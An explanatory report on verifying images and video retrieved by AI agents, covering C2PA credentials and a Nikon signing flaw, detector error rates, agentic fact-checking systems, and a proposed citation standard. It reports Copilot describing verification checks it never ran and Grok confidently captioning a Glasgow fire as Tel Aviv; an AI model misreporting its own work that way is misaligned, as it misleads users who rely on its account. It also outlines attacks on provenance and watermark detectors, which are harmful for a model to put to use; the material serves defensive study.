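For part of September 2025, even a live check of the certificates' status would have passed the fakes, because the flaw was public before Nikon revoked the certificates. The only protection during that period was knowing about the flaw, which an agent with web search could easily have found. If an important claim depends on a credential, the agent should search for known security problems with the camera or software that signed it. It should also download the current trust list, because a saved copy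 may still include a signer that C2PA has since removed.

A revoked certificate isn't evidence that a picture is fake. Someone who photographed a flood with a Z6III on 30 August 2025 did nothing wrong, but her credential is now void. An agent should treat her photograph like one that never had a credential, and look for other evidence.

The agent should also describe a signature as a statement by its signer. For the pug picture, "The credential states that a Nikon Z6III captured this picture" was true, but "a Nikon Z6III captured this picture" was false. Similarly, a technician can truthfully certify a perfect copy of a deepfake. A signature's value as evidence of a scene depends on how much the signer could know about that scene, and the Z6III could not detect whether the picture on its memory card showed a real scene.

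### Three provenance signals

Microsoft's January 2026 report asks what a tool can conclude when it combines a signed credential with other signals. Young and colleagues consider three:

- **Signed provenance** is a C2PA manifest with a valid signature.
- **An imperceptible watermark**, hidden in the picture or sound, usually holds little more than a reference number that can lead to a stored manifest. Detection is a matter of probability, and if a skilled attacker copies the watermark into another picture, the number leads to the wrong manifest.
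- **A fingerprint** sits in a database and not in the file, so there is nothing to strip out. But sometimes two quite different pictures have the same one.

Microsoft has a stake in the report's conclusions because it co-founded C2PA and its researchers built an early prototype of the approach that became Content Credentials. The report recommends that social platforms and public checking tools use C2PA validation by default. It also acknowledges weaknesses in all three signals and predicts that governments and other sophisticated attackers will be able to defeat them even when they are used together.

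### Sixty combinations, twenty of them strong

Young and colleagues start from a favourable case, in which someone creates and signs a file on a secure online service. The service also adds a watermark and stores the file's fingerprint, either of which can be used to recover the signed manifest. They then list what a checking tool might find after errors or attacks.

The manifest check has three possible results, since the manifest can match the file, not match it, or be missing. The watermark and fingerprint checks have five each. One watermark result, for example, is that the tool detects a watermark but the manifest it points to is missing from the database. These results would make 75 combinations (3 × 5 × 5), but the report lists 60, apparently because some of the others are contradictory.

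Suppose a news agency uses such a service for its photograph of a warehouse fire. The table counts the 60 combinations by the confidence the report assigns them, with an example of a copy that could produce each result:

| Confidence | Combinations | What the tool finds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | The file exactly matches a signed manifest | The agency's own file |
| Low | 10 | The watermark leads to a manifest, but the file doesn't match it | A compressed copy on social media |
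| Lowest | 18 | The fingerprint matches, but the watermark leads to no manifest | A copy so compressed that the watermark is unreadable |
| Cannot be asserted | 12 | Neither the watermark nor the fingerprint leads to a manifest | A small crop from a screenshot |

These figures count possible combinations, and the report didn't measure how often each one occurs, so they don't mean that a third of pictures would get a high-confidence result. The report predicts that most files will get no result until C2PA is more common.

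The tool can reach high confidence in two ways. In 16 of the 20 combinations, the file contains a valid manifest that matches it, which is enough on its own. In the other four, the file's own manifest is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest that matches. The second way can defeat an attacker who replaces the agency's manifest, because the watermark still leads to the agency's version.

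The second route works only if the file still matches the stored manifest's hash, as it does when a website removes the manifest without changing the picture. It fails for the compressed copies that are usual on social media.

All 20 strong results depend on a match with a C2PA hash. I think this is mainly because only an exact hash can show that a file is an exact copy, since watermarks and fingerprints are designed to tolerate changes, and not because Microsoft defined "high confidence" to favour its own standard. The same reasoning applies to signed hashes in general, so another standard that used them properly could give the same assurance.

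### Why fingerprints don't qualify

A fingerprint is insensitive to small changes, so it might stay the same if someone edits the number on a police officer's helmet, even though that edit completely changes the evidence in the picture.

An attacker can also alter a picture so that its fingerprint matches that of an unrelated picture, or no longer matches that of the original. The report therefore recommends that a person compare the pictures whenever a fingerprint match matters. This requires storing copies of the pictures, which costs far more than storing fingerprints, especially for video. Young and colleagues conclude that fingerprints are useful for forensic work but can't give high confidence.

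One rating in Microsoft's report seems too strict. If the tool can't read the watermark, but the fingerprint leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file exactly, the report still gives the result its lowest level of confidence. But an exact match is equally strong however the tool found the manifest. An agent could validate the manifest's signature and rely on the match if it trusts the database.

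### Why ordinary offline cameras don't qualify

According to the report, high confidence isn't feasible when a conventional camera or recorder adds provenance offline. The mathematics is the same as online, so a file that matches its signature hasn't changed since the device signed it. But the match doesn't establish whether the signed statements were true to begin with.

Users of a secure online service can't alter its software, and its administrators have an interest in making it work properly. The owner of a personal computer can often alter the software on it. Special hardware can stop the owner from copying the signing key, but it is much less effective at stopping another program from using the key without copying it. An altered program could therefore sign an AI-generated picture as a photograph.

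Phones do better than computers because they isolate apps from one another and can report whether someone has tampered with the system. Some expensive cameras may have protected chips. For ordinary devices, the report recommends a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of the hardware that prepares and signs the manifest.

An enclave alone wouldn't have prevented the Nikon failure. Horshack used a normal camera feature, and an enclave would also have signed the combined picture if the camera had passed it on as a photograph. Young and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, a secure signing system also has to control what goes into it.

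Yet offline signing is most valuable where secure online services are hardest to reach. A person filming an attack during an internet shutdown, for example, can't use an online signing service. The report acknowledges this and recommends that tools still display valid credentials from offline devices, but in a way that discourages people from trusting them too much. An agent can do this by stating the assurance level recorded in the certificate and, where known, that the device signed the file offline.

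### Reversal attacks

In the report's first example of a reversal attack, which makes genuine media look synthetic or the reverse, the attacker needs no forgery at all:

1. The attacker takes a real photograph and uses an AI tool to make a trivial change, such as erasing a piece of litter.
2. The tool adds a watermark and a signed manifest, which truthfully record that AI modified part of the picture.
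3. The attacker circulates this version.
4. Someone checks it with a tool that reads only the watermark and reports "AI-generated or modified".

If the photograph shows a police charge, the police can now point to that result and call the whole scene fake, even though every technical statement in the chain is true.

A better tool reads the full manifest and shows a thumbnail of the original picture with the edited area marked, so the viewer can see that AI removed some litter and didn't change the officers. This works only if the editing software recorded those details and the manifest survived. The size of the edited area isn't a reliable guide to how much the edit matters, since a new face or badge number may cover very few pixels. An agent should check whether the edit affects the part of the picture that supports the claim.

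An agent can do better by finding the photograph from before the AI edit. A signature on that version with a timestamp earlier than the edit would be strong evidence that the edited version came second. The report suggests that photographers could one day store their manifests in a shared system for this purpose.

In the opposite attack, someone removes the marks from an AI-generated picture and gives it a new credential with a stolen certificate. A validator can reject the picture if it has a record of the theft, but until someone reports the theft, even a thorough validator may accept the picture. Horshack got the same result with the pug picture without stealing a certificate, because his own camera had a genuine one.

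Another attack changes the capture date in ordinary metadata to make an old disaster look current or a current one look old. This attack doesn't work on tools that display only signed data. Young and colleagues worry that California's platform rules could make it easier, because the requirement to show data that follows a "widely adopted" standard might cover unsigned Exif data.

A forger can also paste the Content Credentials logo onto a picture. An agent that looks only at the image might mistake the logo for a credential, much as Grok mistook a generator's logo for the name of a news programme. The logo is not evidence unless a validator finds a manifest for the picture.

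### Whether to show only the strongest results

Young and colleagues advise the makers of checking tools to consider showing the public only high-confidence results. If a tool also shows weaker results, it should clearly distinguish them from the high-confidence ones. They worry that people will read "possible match" as "match", or "AI-modified" as "fake". They would let forensic investigators see the weaker signals, because investigators can weigh them against other evidence.

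Following this advice would prevent the attack on the police photograph in many cases. Suppose a social media site compresses the attacker's version, which loses its manifest but keeps its watermark. The file no longer matches the stored manifest, so the tool would show nothing, and the attacker couldn't use it to discredit the picture.

But the tool would also show nothing for most genuine pictures. The report says people may become more suspicious of such pictures as credentials spread, which would hurt witnesses whose devices can't sign anything. It recommends more research on how to display results and better public education, but these won't do much for a witness whose video people are dismissing today. It also suggests that tools might later display an explicit message that they can't establish a file's provenance. That would be more honest than a blank space, though some people would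 still read it as a warning.

AI labels mean different things on different platforms. Young and colleagues shared an AI-generated picture with a Content Credential on several platforms. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, displayed the credential automatically. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, an AI label appeared after the uploader chose to add one. An agent that finds such a label should therefore check whether it comes from a validated credential or from the uploader.

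The advice suits a small label in a social feed better than it suits an agent, which has room to explain and can investigate further. A watermark or fingerprint match can lead the agent to the original file, which it can validate and cite instead. The agent would treat weak signals as leads and base what it tells the reader on the evidence it finds by following them.

An agent may not have access to those signals, however. If anyone can query a watermark detector, an attacker can submit altered copies of a picture until the detector stops finding the mark, or use the results to work out how to forge it. Microsoft's report recommends extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company makes its detector public. An agent that checks watermarks for any user is in effect a public detector, so companies have reason to limit its access too. An agent without access should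 say that it did not check for a watermark.

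## Synthetic-image detectors and agents that investigate images

Most pictures an agent retrieves have no credential or watermark it can read, but detector software can still estimate from a picture's content whether it is synthetic. Developers typically train detectors on large collections of generated and genuine images. The detector gives each new picture a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 usually counts as AI-generated. How far an agent should trust the result depends on how many fakes the detector misses, how many genuine pictures it flags, and how common fakes are among the pictures the agent handles.

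### Detectors on pictures from the open web

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error on pictures that had circulated online. It contains 600 images that AI had made or edited and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. AI models searched news sites, fact-checks and social posts for candidates. Human reviewers accepted a picture as AI-made only if they had specific evidence about it, such as the creator's admission or the original photograph. No detector was used in the selection; using one would have favoured fakes that detectors can catch.

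Ten conventional detectors caught 28% of the AI images on average and flagged 12% of the genuine photographs. Six language models with special forensic training caught 39% and flagged 18%. Eight general-purpose models, such as Gemini and GPT, did better than either group, catching 52% and flagging 6%. One conventional detector, PGC, barely distinguished between the two kinds of image, flagging 15.5% of the AI images and 14.6% of the photographs.

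The same detectors score much higher on older test sets. PE-518, which the researchers trained themselves, averaged 95% balanced accuracy on eight older sets but 61% on this one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine pictures accepted, so guessing scores 50%. Chrysidis and colleagues also report that detection of AI-generated images from X got steadily worse as newer generators appeared.

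Small edits are especially hard to catch. In one case, someone removed two parked vehicles from a photograph of a storefront and submitted the result as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems both accepted the original and flagged the edited version. Across 20 such pairs of original and edited images, the best system, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged both images correctly in eight.

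The general-purpose models owe part of their lead to clues outside the picture. For 126 of the AI images, the benchmark includes both the file as the researchers found it, often a whole post, and a crop of the picture alone. Cropping lowered these models' average detection rate by 13 percentage points. The drop was 45 points for the 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation and text about the claim. For example, GPT-5.6 rejected a Sora-watermarked post about a train but accepted the crop as plausible news footage. Knowledge of events also helps, as when Kimi K3 flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the real sign had survived the 2025 wildfires.

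The false-alarm rates may be lower than those an agent would encounter. Five news websites supplied 565 of the 638 genuine photographs, and compressed pictures taken by bystanders could well cause more false alarms. The AI images are also a selected group, because they include only fakes that someone had exposed.

### People and models on evidence photographs

The pictures in consumer and insurance disputes usually show ordinary things, such as a cracked phone screen or a dented car. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 such genuine photographs in ten categories. GPT-4o wrote a description of each, and six image generators each made a picture from every description, for a total of 1,200 fakes. Then 136 people without forensic training, who knew that some of the images might be AI-generated, each judged ten genuine and ten synthetic images.

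People missed 34.6% of the fakes and rejected 35.8% of the genuine photographs. They did worst on genuine receipts, rejecting 51% of them, often because of creases and warping that real receipts have.

Four general-purpose models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, made almost the opposite errors. They rejected no genuine photographs in 800 judgments, but they missed 56% of the fakes on average and 94% of those from Gemini 3 Pro's image generator. (In the Tow Center's test, however, every chatbot rejected at least one genuine news photograph.) Three older purpose-built detectors also rarely flagged genuine photographs, but one caught none of the 1,200 fakes and the best caught 9%.

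Having several models vote wouldn't help much, because all four missed the same 39% of the fakes. If their errors had been independent, all four would have missed only about 10%.

The models' stated confidence was also misleading. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence 5 out of 7, but 29% of the time when it rated it 7. I think this is partly because fakes outnumber genuine photographs six to one in the test. A model that labels most pictures real with high confidence will often be wrong on such a test, but would look well calibrated on one with few fakes.

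The models' explanations are a more general problem. GPT-5.1 used stock phrases about natural textures or the absence of visible AI artifacts in 96% of its reasons for calling a picture real. An agent that repeats such a phrase gives the reader nothing to check. Some participants reasoned about the scene itself. One rejected a picture of burnt toast plated with fresh tomatoes because nobody would serve burnt food that way, while all four models called it real.

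### What a detector's verdict is worth

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine pictures. These figures are illustrative, and no system in WildAIGC-Bench caught close to 90%. An agent runs the detector on 1,000 pictures, 100 of which are fake. It flags 90 of the fakes and 90 of the 900 genuine pictures, so a flagged picture has a 50% chance of being fake. If 500 of the 1,000 are fake, the detector flags 450 fakes and 50 genuine pictures, and the chance rises to 90%.

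In general, let *b* be the share of pictures that are fake, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The chance that a flagged picture is fake is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The table shows the results of this formula for the illustrative detector and then for measured rates. The rates for people come from the study of legal evidence, and the other measured rates come from WildAIGC-Bench.

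| System | Fakes caught | Genuine pictures flagged | Chance that a flagged picture is fake, if 1 in 10 is | Same, if half are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative detector | 90% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Average of ten conventional detectors | 27.6% | 11.6% | 21% | 70% |
| B-Free, the best conventional detector | 36.3% | 3.1% | 56% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best system overall | 60.0% | 1.6% | 81% | 97% |
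| People without forensic training | 65.4% | 35.8% | 17% | 65% |

B-Free catches far fewer fakes than the illustrative detector, but it raises fewer false alarms for each fake it catches, so an image it flags is slightly more likely to be fake. An agent choosing a detector should therefore consider the false-alarm rate as well as the headline accuracy.

If a detector doesn't flag a picture, that is only weak evidence that the picture is genuine. If half the pictures are fake, one that Gemini 3.8 Flash doesn't flag still has a 29% chance of being fake. For the average conventional detector, the chance is 45%, only slightly below the 50% before the test.

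A flag isn't conclusive either, even from a model that raised no false alarms in testing. The study by Tan and colleagues tested each model on 200 genuine photographs, and a model with a true false-alarm rate of about 1.5% could flag none of them. If one picture in ten is fake, a picture flagged by a model with that false-alarm rate and the models' average detection rate of 44% would have a 77% chance of being fake.

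The agent rarely knows *b*. It is presumably higher for a shocking picture from an anonymous account than for one on a news agency's website, but nobody has measured it for the pictures that agents retrieve. The agent can't get *b* from the detector's score either, so it shouldn't report a score of 0.9 as a 90% probability that the picture is fake.

### A false caption leaves no trace in the pixels

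Suppose someone posts a genuine photograph of a car burning in Paris in 2023 and says it shows a protest in October 2026. The detector receives only the picture, so it gives the same score whether the caption is true or false. Even a perfect detector would pass this photograph. WildAIGC-Bench also treats a genuine photograph with a false caption as genuine, so flagging it would count as an error.

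Such photographs were the largest category among the misleading image posts that Chrysidis and colleagues collected. The average conventional detector would wrongly flag about 12% of them as synthetic. A reader who relied on those flags would be right to distrust the posts, but would wrongly conclude that someone had fabricated the scene.

Giving a detector's results to an agent can also make the agent perform worse. In *Fact or Fake?*, Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses search and image tools to gather evidence about an image and its text. One AI model then argues for the claim, another argues against it, and a third decides. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. On two sets of image–text claims, the system scored about 0.81 and 0.55, while detectors alone scored 0.26 to 0.53 on the first set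 and 0.33 to 0.49 on the second.

When the researchers added detector results to the system's evidence, its scores fell by 0.04 to 0.08. They attribute the drop to misleading assumptions about authenticity. An agent that learns a picture is unaltered may treat this as support for the caption, although an unaltered picture can have a false caption.

### Deciding which detector to believe

Li, Bongini and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Agentic Forensics*, asked whether AI models can work out when a detector deserves belief. They used seven detectors, each designed for certain kinds of manipulation, such as wholly generated images, altered faces or local edits. The full system works in three steps:

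1. All seven detectors examine the picture.
2. In the triage step, each detector gets its own auditor, an AI model that reads a short description of what the detector is for, looks at the picture and the score, and keeps or discards the result.
3. In the arbitration step, another AI model, the judge, weighs the remaining results, gives a verdict and names the detector on which it mainly relied.

In the judge's prompt, the researchers warn that detectors raise false alarms. They assume that each picture has at most one kind of manipulation, so they also explain that detectors for different kinds can't all be right when they flag the same picture.

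A genuine photograph of zebras shows why triage is useful. Two detectors of altered faces reported manipulation, and their auditors discarded both results because the picture contains no human face. But a detector of local edits gave the photograph the maximum score of 1.0, and its auditor endorsed this false alarm and passed it to the judge because the suspicious area closely matched two of the zebras.

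The researchers tested several versions on 100 manipulated and 100 genuine pictures from sources not in the detectors' training data. In the table, each row from the third onwards adds one change to the row above it.

| Version | Manipulated pictures caught | Genuine pictures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged detector scores, no AI model | 100% | 7% |
| One AI model does the triage and arbitration together | 96% | 37% |
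| Separate auditors | 98% | 39% |
| Warnings in the judge's prompt | 95% | 47% |
| GPT-5 as the judge, replacing the smaller Gemma 4 | 86% | 82% |

Averaging the scores produced a system that flagged almost every image as manipulated. If one image in ten were fake, an image flagged by this system would have an 11% chance of being fake, barely above the 10% chance before testing. An image flagged by the version with GPT-5 would have a 35% chance of being fake.

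Li and colleagues credit triage with an improvement of about ten points on genuine pictures. That figure compares the single model with a version that has both auditors and warnings, so it includes the effect of the warnings in the prompt. Adding auditors alone gained two points, or two pictures, and the warnings gained another eight. On a second set of pictures, which were closer to the detectors' training data, the auditors gained one point and the warnings about ten.

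Triage helped more with the reasons for a verdict. With separate auditors, the share of manipulated pictures for which the judge named a suitable detector rose from 70% to 77%. The reasons matter because a judge can reach the right verdict by luck. The version with GPT-5 caught 86 of the 100 manipulated pictures, but for 14 of those 86 it relied on a detector that wasn't designed for that kind of manipulation.

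Among the versions that used AI models, the choice of judge made the largest difference. GPT-5 accepted 35 more genuine pictures than Gemma 4 but also missed nine more manipulated ones. The whole system still checks only whether someone manipulated the picture, so the 2023 photograph of the burning car would pass.

### How EviScene investigates a picture

In *EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent receives one image without a caption and a general instruction to verify it, so it has to work out what needs checking. It must decide whether the situation in the image is "supported" or "refuted" and explain why, but it doesn't have to determine how the image was made. The system in *RW-Post* (2026) instead starts from a post's claim and divides the work among five agents, one of which runs reverse image searches.

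EviScene has 13 tools and can take up to 24 actions per image. Some tools examine the picture, for instance by reading text or enlarging a region. Others search the web by words or by image, open pages, and compare the picture with a reference image. After each result, the agent records what it has established and what remains unresolved, then chooses its next action. If a search identifies a building, for example, the agent can return to the picture and check whether the sign above the door is right.

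One test picture involves a museum. A page confirming that the museum exists would not be enough, because the agent needs evidence that distinguishes an opening from the construction stage documented in the records.

Several of the agent's rules address errors that chatbots made in the earlier cases:

- A search result is only a lead until the agent has opened the page or compared the image.
- A search that finds nothing doesn't by itself prove that the picture is false. GPT-5 made this mistake with the photograph from Gaza.
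- A tool that fails provides no evidence either way.
- Signs of AI generation, such as malformed fingers, are not grounds for "refuted". The agent needs a factual contradiction.
- The final report must identify the recorded tool results on which it relies. Copilot's report of imaginary checks would have broken this rule.

The rule about empty searches is less strict than it sounds, because the instructions also allow repeated empty searches to count towards a judgment about the whole event.

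#### Data and training

The researchers built EviLens, a collection of 10,174 images, of which 3,114 are supported and 7,060 refuted. They made most of the images with AI, either to show a documented situation or to introduce a particular error, such as a wrong score or a meeting that never took place. The other 1,928 came from the web. Two experts reviewed each image and its evidence, and a third settled disagreements.

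EviScene can run on any capable model, but Wang and colleagues also trained a small one, Qwen3.5-9B, specifically for it. A much larger Qwen model first carried out investigations, and they trained the small model to imitate the 4,872 that passed a review.

In the second stage, Gemini 3.7 Flash searched the small model's own investigations for the earliest recoverable mistake. Gemini then wrote a hint about procedure that didn't reveal the answer, and a frozen copy of the small model continued from that point with the hint. If the new attempt corrected the mistake and reached a well-supported verdict, the researchers trained the small model to make the same choice without the hint.

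#### Scoring and results

EviScene is graded on its evidence as well as its verdict. Gemini 3.7 Flash compares each answer with reference material that the agent can't see. An answer counts as sufficiently supported only if the verdict is correct and the stated reasons establish the decisive fact. The test used 1,527 images that were not in the training set, and the researchers blocked fact-checking websites, so the agent couldn't look up a published correction.

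| Model | Method | Balanced accuracy | Correct with sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Looking at the image only | 65.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | EviScene, before training | 72.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | EviScene, after training | 79.1% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Looking only | 75.9% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | EviScene | 78.1% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Looking only | 75.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | EviScene | 81.6% | 42.9% |

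For GPT-5.5, investigating raised balanced accuracy by about two points but raised the share of answers with sufficient evidence by 47 points. A test that graded only verdicts would have shown almost no benefit from the searches. Models that only looked at the images scored low on evidence partly because they had to give a reason but couldn't look anything up. Gemini 3.1 Pro's balanced accuracy didn't improve with the tools, and it rejected about 70% of the supported images with or without them.

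Before training, the small model was also biased toward rejecting images. It rejected 49% of the supported images and accepted 7% of the refuted ones. After training, it rejected 20% of the supported images and accepted 22% of the refuted ones. The imitation stage produced nearly all of this improvement in balance, and the stage with hints added little.

The researchers also switched off some of the trained agent's tools. Without web search, the share of answers with sufficient evidence fell from 52% to 36%. It fell to 40% without the two image-search tools, and to 46% when the agent couldn't open pages or compare reference images. The model had learned to rely on all of these tools, so a model trained without one of them might show a smaller drop.

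On the 289 test images from the web, which are closest to what an agent would meet in practice, the trained agent was only slightly more accurate than the same model judging by looking alone, with 77% balanced accuracy compared with 74%. But half of the trained agent's answers had sufficient evidence, up from 3%.

#### What an EviScene verdict leaves unsettled

A "supported" picture may be AI-generated. Of the 3,114 supported images in EviLens, the researchers generated 2,073 with AI to show situations that really occurred. A news agent could therefore mislead readers by citing a supported AI picture of a real state dinner as a photograph of the dinner. To cite a picture as a photograph, the agent still has to find out who made it, and a detector's flag can be a useful prompt to check.

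EviScene also lacks a caption, so it can catch a false date or place only if it appears in the image, as in a screenshot of a post. If the agent receives only the photograph of the burning car, "supported" would be the correct answer, because a car did burn. To test the caption, an agent has to add it to the question. *MIC* includes the claim in its tests. It pairs each claim with a genuine image and an AI-generated version with one detail that contradicts the claimed place, culture or time.

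The reliability of an investigating agent's "refuted" verdicts also depends on how common false cases are. "Refuted" is the correct verdict for about three quarters of the test images, and the trained agent is right 92% of the time when it gives that verdict. If it were correct for only one image in ten, the same error rates would make the agent's "refuted" verdicts right 30% of the time.

The evidence score also warrants caution. The grader, Gemini 3.7 Flash, judges the reasons in the final answer against its own reference material, so the score doesn't directly measure whether the cited pages contain what the agent attributes to them. Gemini also helped train the small model that got the highest evidence score, so that score may partly reflect habits the model learned from Gemini.

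Even by this score, about 400 of the trained agent's roughly 1,200 correct verdicts lacked sufficient evidence. EviScene's instructions describe incomplete evidence as uncertainty but still require a verdict of supported or refuted. In those 400 cases, an agent answering a reader could instead have reported what it found and said that this didn't settle the question.

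## A standard for agents, applied to one retrieved video

Unlike EviScene, an agent that answers a person can say it doesn't know. Developers and broadcasters already ask for this kind of honesty in their published rules.

### What published rules ask for

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in its public Model Spec. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, as OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An OpenAI model would break this rule if it listed checks it had never run, as Copilot did with the photograph from Myanmar.

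The company had already updated the Spec in August. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises and a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both apply to retrieved videos. A user who asks how many people died in "this Tel Aviv fire" is assuming the fire was in Tel Aviv, and a model that can't open the video should say so.

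Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October version with its predecessor. OpenAI added a section telling models to support human oversight and make their actions legible, and a readable log of tool calls would help with this. The ranking of whose instructions count is fundamentally unchanged. In the version from a year earlier, OpenAI (2025) gave images and tool outputs no authority as instructions by default, so an agent should ignore an instruction in a caption to call a video verified. But this rule covers only commands, and a caption that gives the wrong city can still mislead the agent.

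*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026) quotes OpenAI's acknowledgment that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so the Spec is evidence of how OpenAI wants its models to behave rather than how they actually behave.

Anthropic has a comparable document, a constitution for its Claude models. *Claude's new constitution* says that Anthropic may also give Claude supplementary guidelines on specific issues, such as tool integrations, and that these should never conflict with the constitution. Such guidelines often supply detailed knowledge that Claude lacks by default. A procedure for checking videos would fit better in these guidelines than in a statement of general principles.

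In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated a study led by the BBC. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity (EBU, 2025). According to infoDOCKET's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The journalists used free consumer versions between 24 May and 10 June, according to Search Engine Journal, so these rates apply to models that the companies have since replaced.

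In a toolkit accompanying the study, the EBU and BBC name four components of a good answer to a news question: accuracy, context, a clear distinction between opinion and fact, and sourcing. Information Literacy's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) quotes the toolkit's test for context, which is whether the assistant is "providing all relevant and necessary information". An answer that shows a genuine video of a march without its date could fail this test.

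None of these documents appears to say how an agent should authenticate an image or video. The general duties they set out still apply, but an agent could sincerely try to be accurate, link to its source and still cite a false caption.

### Eight duties

The standard in the table is a synthesis of the earlier cases. No developer, court or broadcaster has adopted it.

| Duty | What the agent does | Where the duty comes from |
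|---|---|---|
| State the exact claim | Writes down what the item is supposed to prove, including the place, date and cause | Rule 901, which tests an item against what its proponent claims it is |
| Open the file and its page | Looks at the picture or video itself and reads the text around it | Full Fact's trial, in which chatbots described a rally picture as a bus and a car boot sale |
| Log the address, time and hash | Saves the copy as well, so that someone else can examine it | The Berkeley Protocol's capture record and the archivists' rules on copies |
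| Validate any credential | Runs a validator and asks the issuer whether it has revoked the certificate | The Nikon camera that signed a picture of a pug flying an airliner |
| Seek the earliest copy by pixel match | Searches with the picture, or with stills from the video, instead of a description | The Tow Center's test, in which a chatbot placed a Moroccan kitchen in Kharkiv |
| Check the place and date against independent sources | Uses evidence that doesn't derive from the post | Bellingcat's satellite images of the execution site near Benghazi |
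| Report only checks it ran | Takes each check and its result from the log | Copilot's invented searches |
| Word the citation to fit the result | Chooses between proof, an attributed claim, an unverified item and leaving the item out | The difference between admitting a video in court and finding it genuine |

Running a detector isn't one of the duties, because a flag is only a reason to look harder for whoever made the picture.

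An agent can stop before it has finished the list, provided that its wording reflects how far it got. The four wordings differ in who vouches for the item:

- **Proof:** "This video shows a fire near Glasgow Central Station." The agent itself vouches for the video.
- **Attributed claim:** "The BBC says this video shows a fire in Glasgow." An identifiable publisher vouches for the video, and the agent vouches only for the fact that the publisher said so.
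- **Unverified:** "This clip appears to show a large fire, but I could not establish where." Nobody vouches for the place.
- **Left out:** The agent doesn't show the item, because it is probably false, doesn't bear on the claim or could harm someone. If the user asked about that item, the agent explains what it found instead.

An attribution is useful only if the named source has something to lose by being wrong. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports that, during the first days of the war with Iran, X's head of product said the company had found one man running 31 accounts that posted AI-made war videos. The man had hacked all of them and renamed them "Iran War Monitor" or something similar. An agent that wrote "an account called Iran War Monitor says" would have seemed to be citing an organisation, and matching posts from all 31 accounts would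 still have been one source.

### How sure an agent should be

Let *p* be the probability that an item is what the citation presents it as, *B* the benefit of a right citation and *C* the harm of a wrong one. By the same reasoning as for courts, with the harm of rejecting a genuine video counted as a benefit forgone, citing the item as proof is worthwhile when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If *C* is nine times *B*, the agent needs to be more than 90% sure.

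This version compares citing the item as proof with leaving it out. But an agent can also show the item with a caveat, which often preserves most of the benefit and avoids much of the harm. Suppose that the outcomes have these values, in arbitrary units:

| Wording | If the item is authentic | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | +10 | −18 |
| Shown with a caveat | +8 | −3 |
| Left out | 0 | 0 |

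An agent with these values should leave the item out below 27%, show it with a caveat between 27% and 88%, and cite it as proof above 88%. Above 27% (3 ÷ 11), showing the item with a caveat is better than leaving it out. Above 64% (18 ÷ 28), citing it as proof is also better than leaving it out, but it is better than the caveat only above 88% (15 ÷ 17), because it adds just 2 units of benefit over the caveat and risks 15 more units of harm.

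The width of the middle range depends on how seriously readers take caveats. If a false item shown with a caveat does 12 units of harm instead of 3, the range shrinks to between 60% and 75%, and the agent has to leave out many items it could otherwise have shown.

The probability has to cover the whole claim. An agent might be 97% sure that a clip shows a particular fire but only 60% sure that someone lit it on purpose. It can then cite the clip as proof of the fire but not of arson.

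Nobody can estimate *p* to the nearest percentage point for a clip of a burning building. The rule is still useful because a developer can test whether an agent follows it. With a 90% bar, fewer than one in ten of the agent's "proof" citations should be wrong in the long run. If 30 out of 200 are wrong, the agent is too confident.

### The Glasgow fire clip

On Sunday 8 March 2026, a fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station. RTÉ reports that a verified Turkish-language account on X shared a video of the fire the same day, claiming it showed "firefighting efforts" in Tel Aviv after an Iranian missile attack. When a user asked Grok about the video, it replied that the video showed a major blaze in a Tel Aviv building, "consistent with reports of Iranian missile debris impacts". It later said the video showed a residential fire in Tel Aviv in 2024. ChatGPT also placed the fire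 in Tel Aviv when Full Fact asked.

Suppose that a user had sent the post to an agent that evening and asked, "Is this Tel Aviv after the missile attack?"

The claim has three parts: the building is in Tel Aviv, the fire is recent, and a missile caused it. Grok's reply treated these as one claim. Reports of missile debris falling in Israel could be accurate even if this video shows something else, and confirming that the video is from Tel Aviv wouldn't establish what started the fire.

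The agent then opens the post and the video. X's moderation system had a note saying that the fire wasn't in Tel Aviv, but only certain types of users could see the note, so an agent that reads the page from outside the platform might not receive it. If the agent's tool returns only text, the agent hasn't seen the fire and has to say so or find a tool that can download the video.

Next, the agent saves the file with the post's address, the retrieval time and the hash. The log should include the agent's answer as well as the video. Grok's first reply is no longer on X, so people can examine the mistake only because journalists recorded the reply.

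Neither Full Fact nor RTÉ mentions a Content Credential. Social platforms often remove these credentials, so if the validator finds none in the copy on X, the agent records that result without lowering its estimate.

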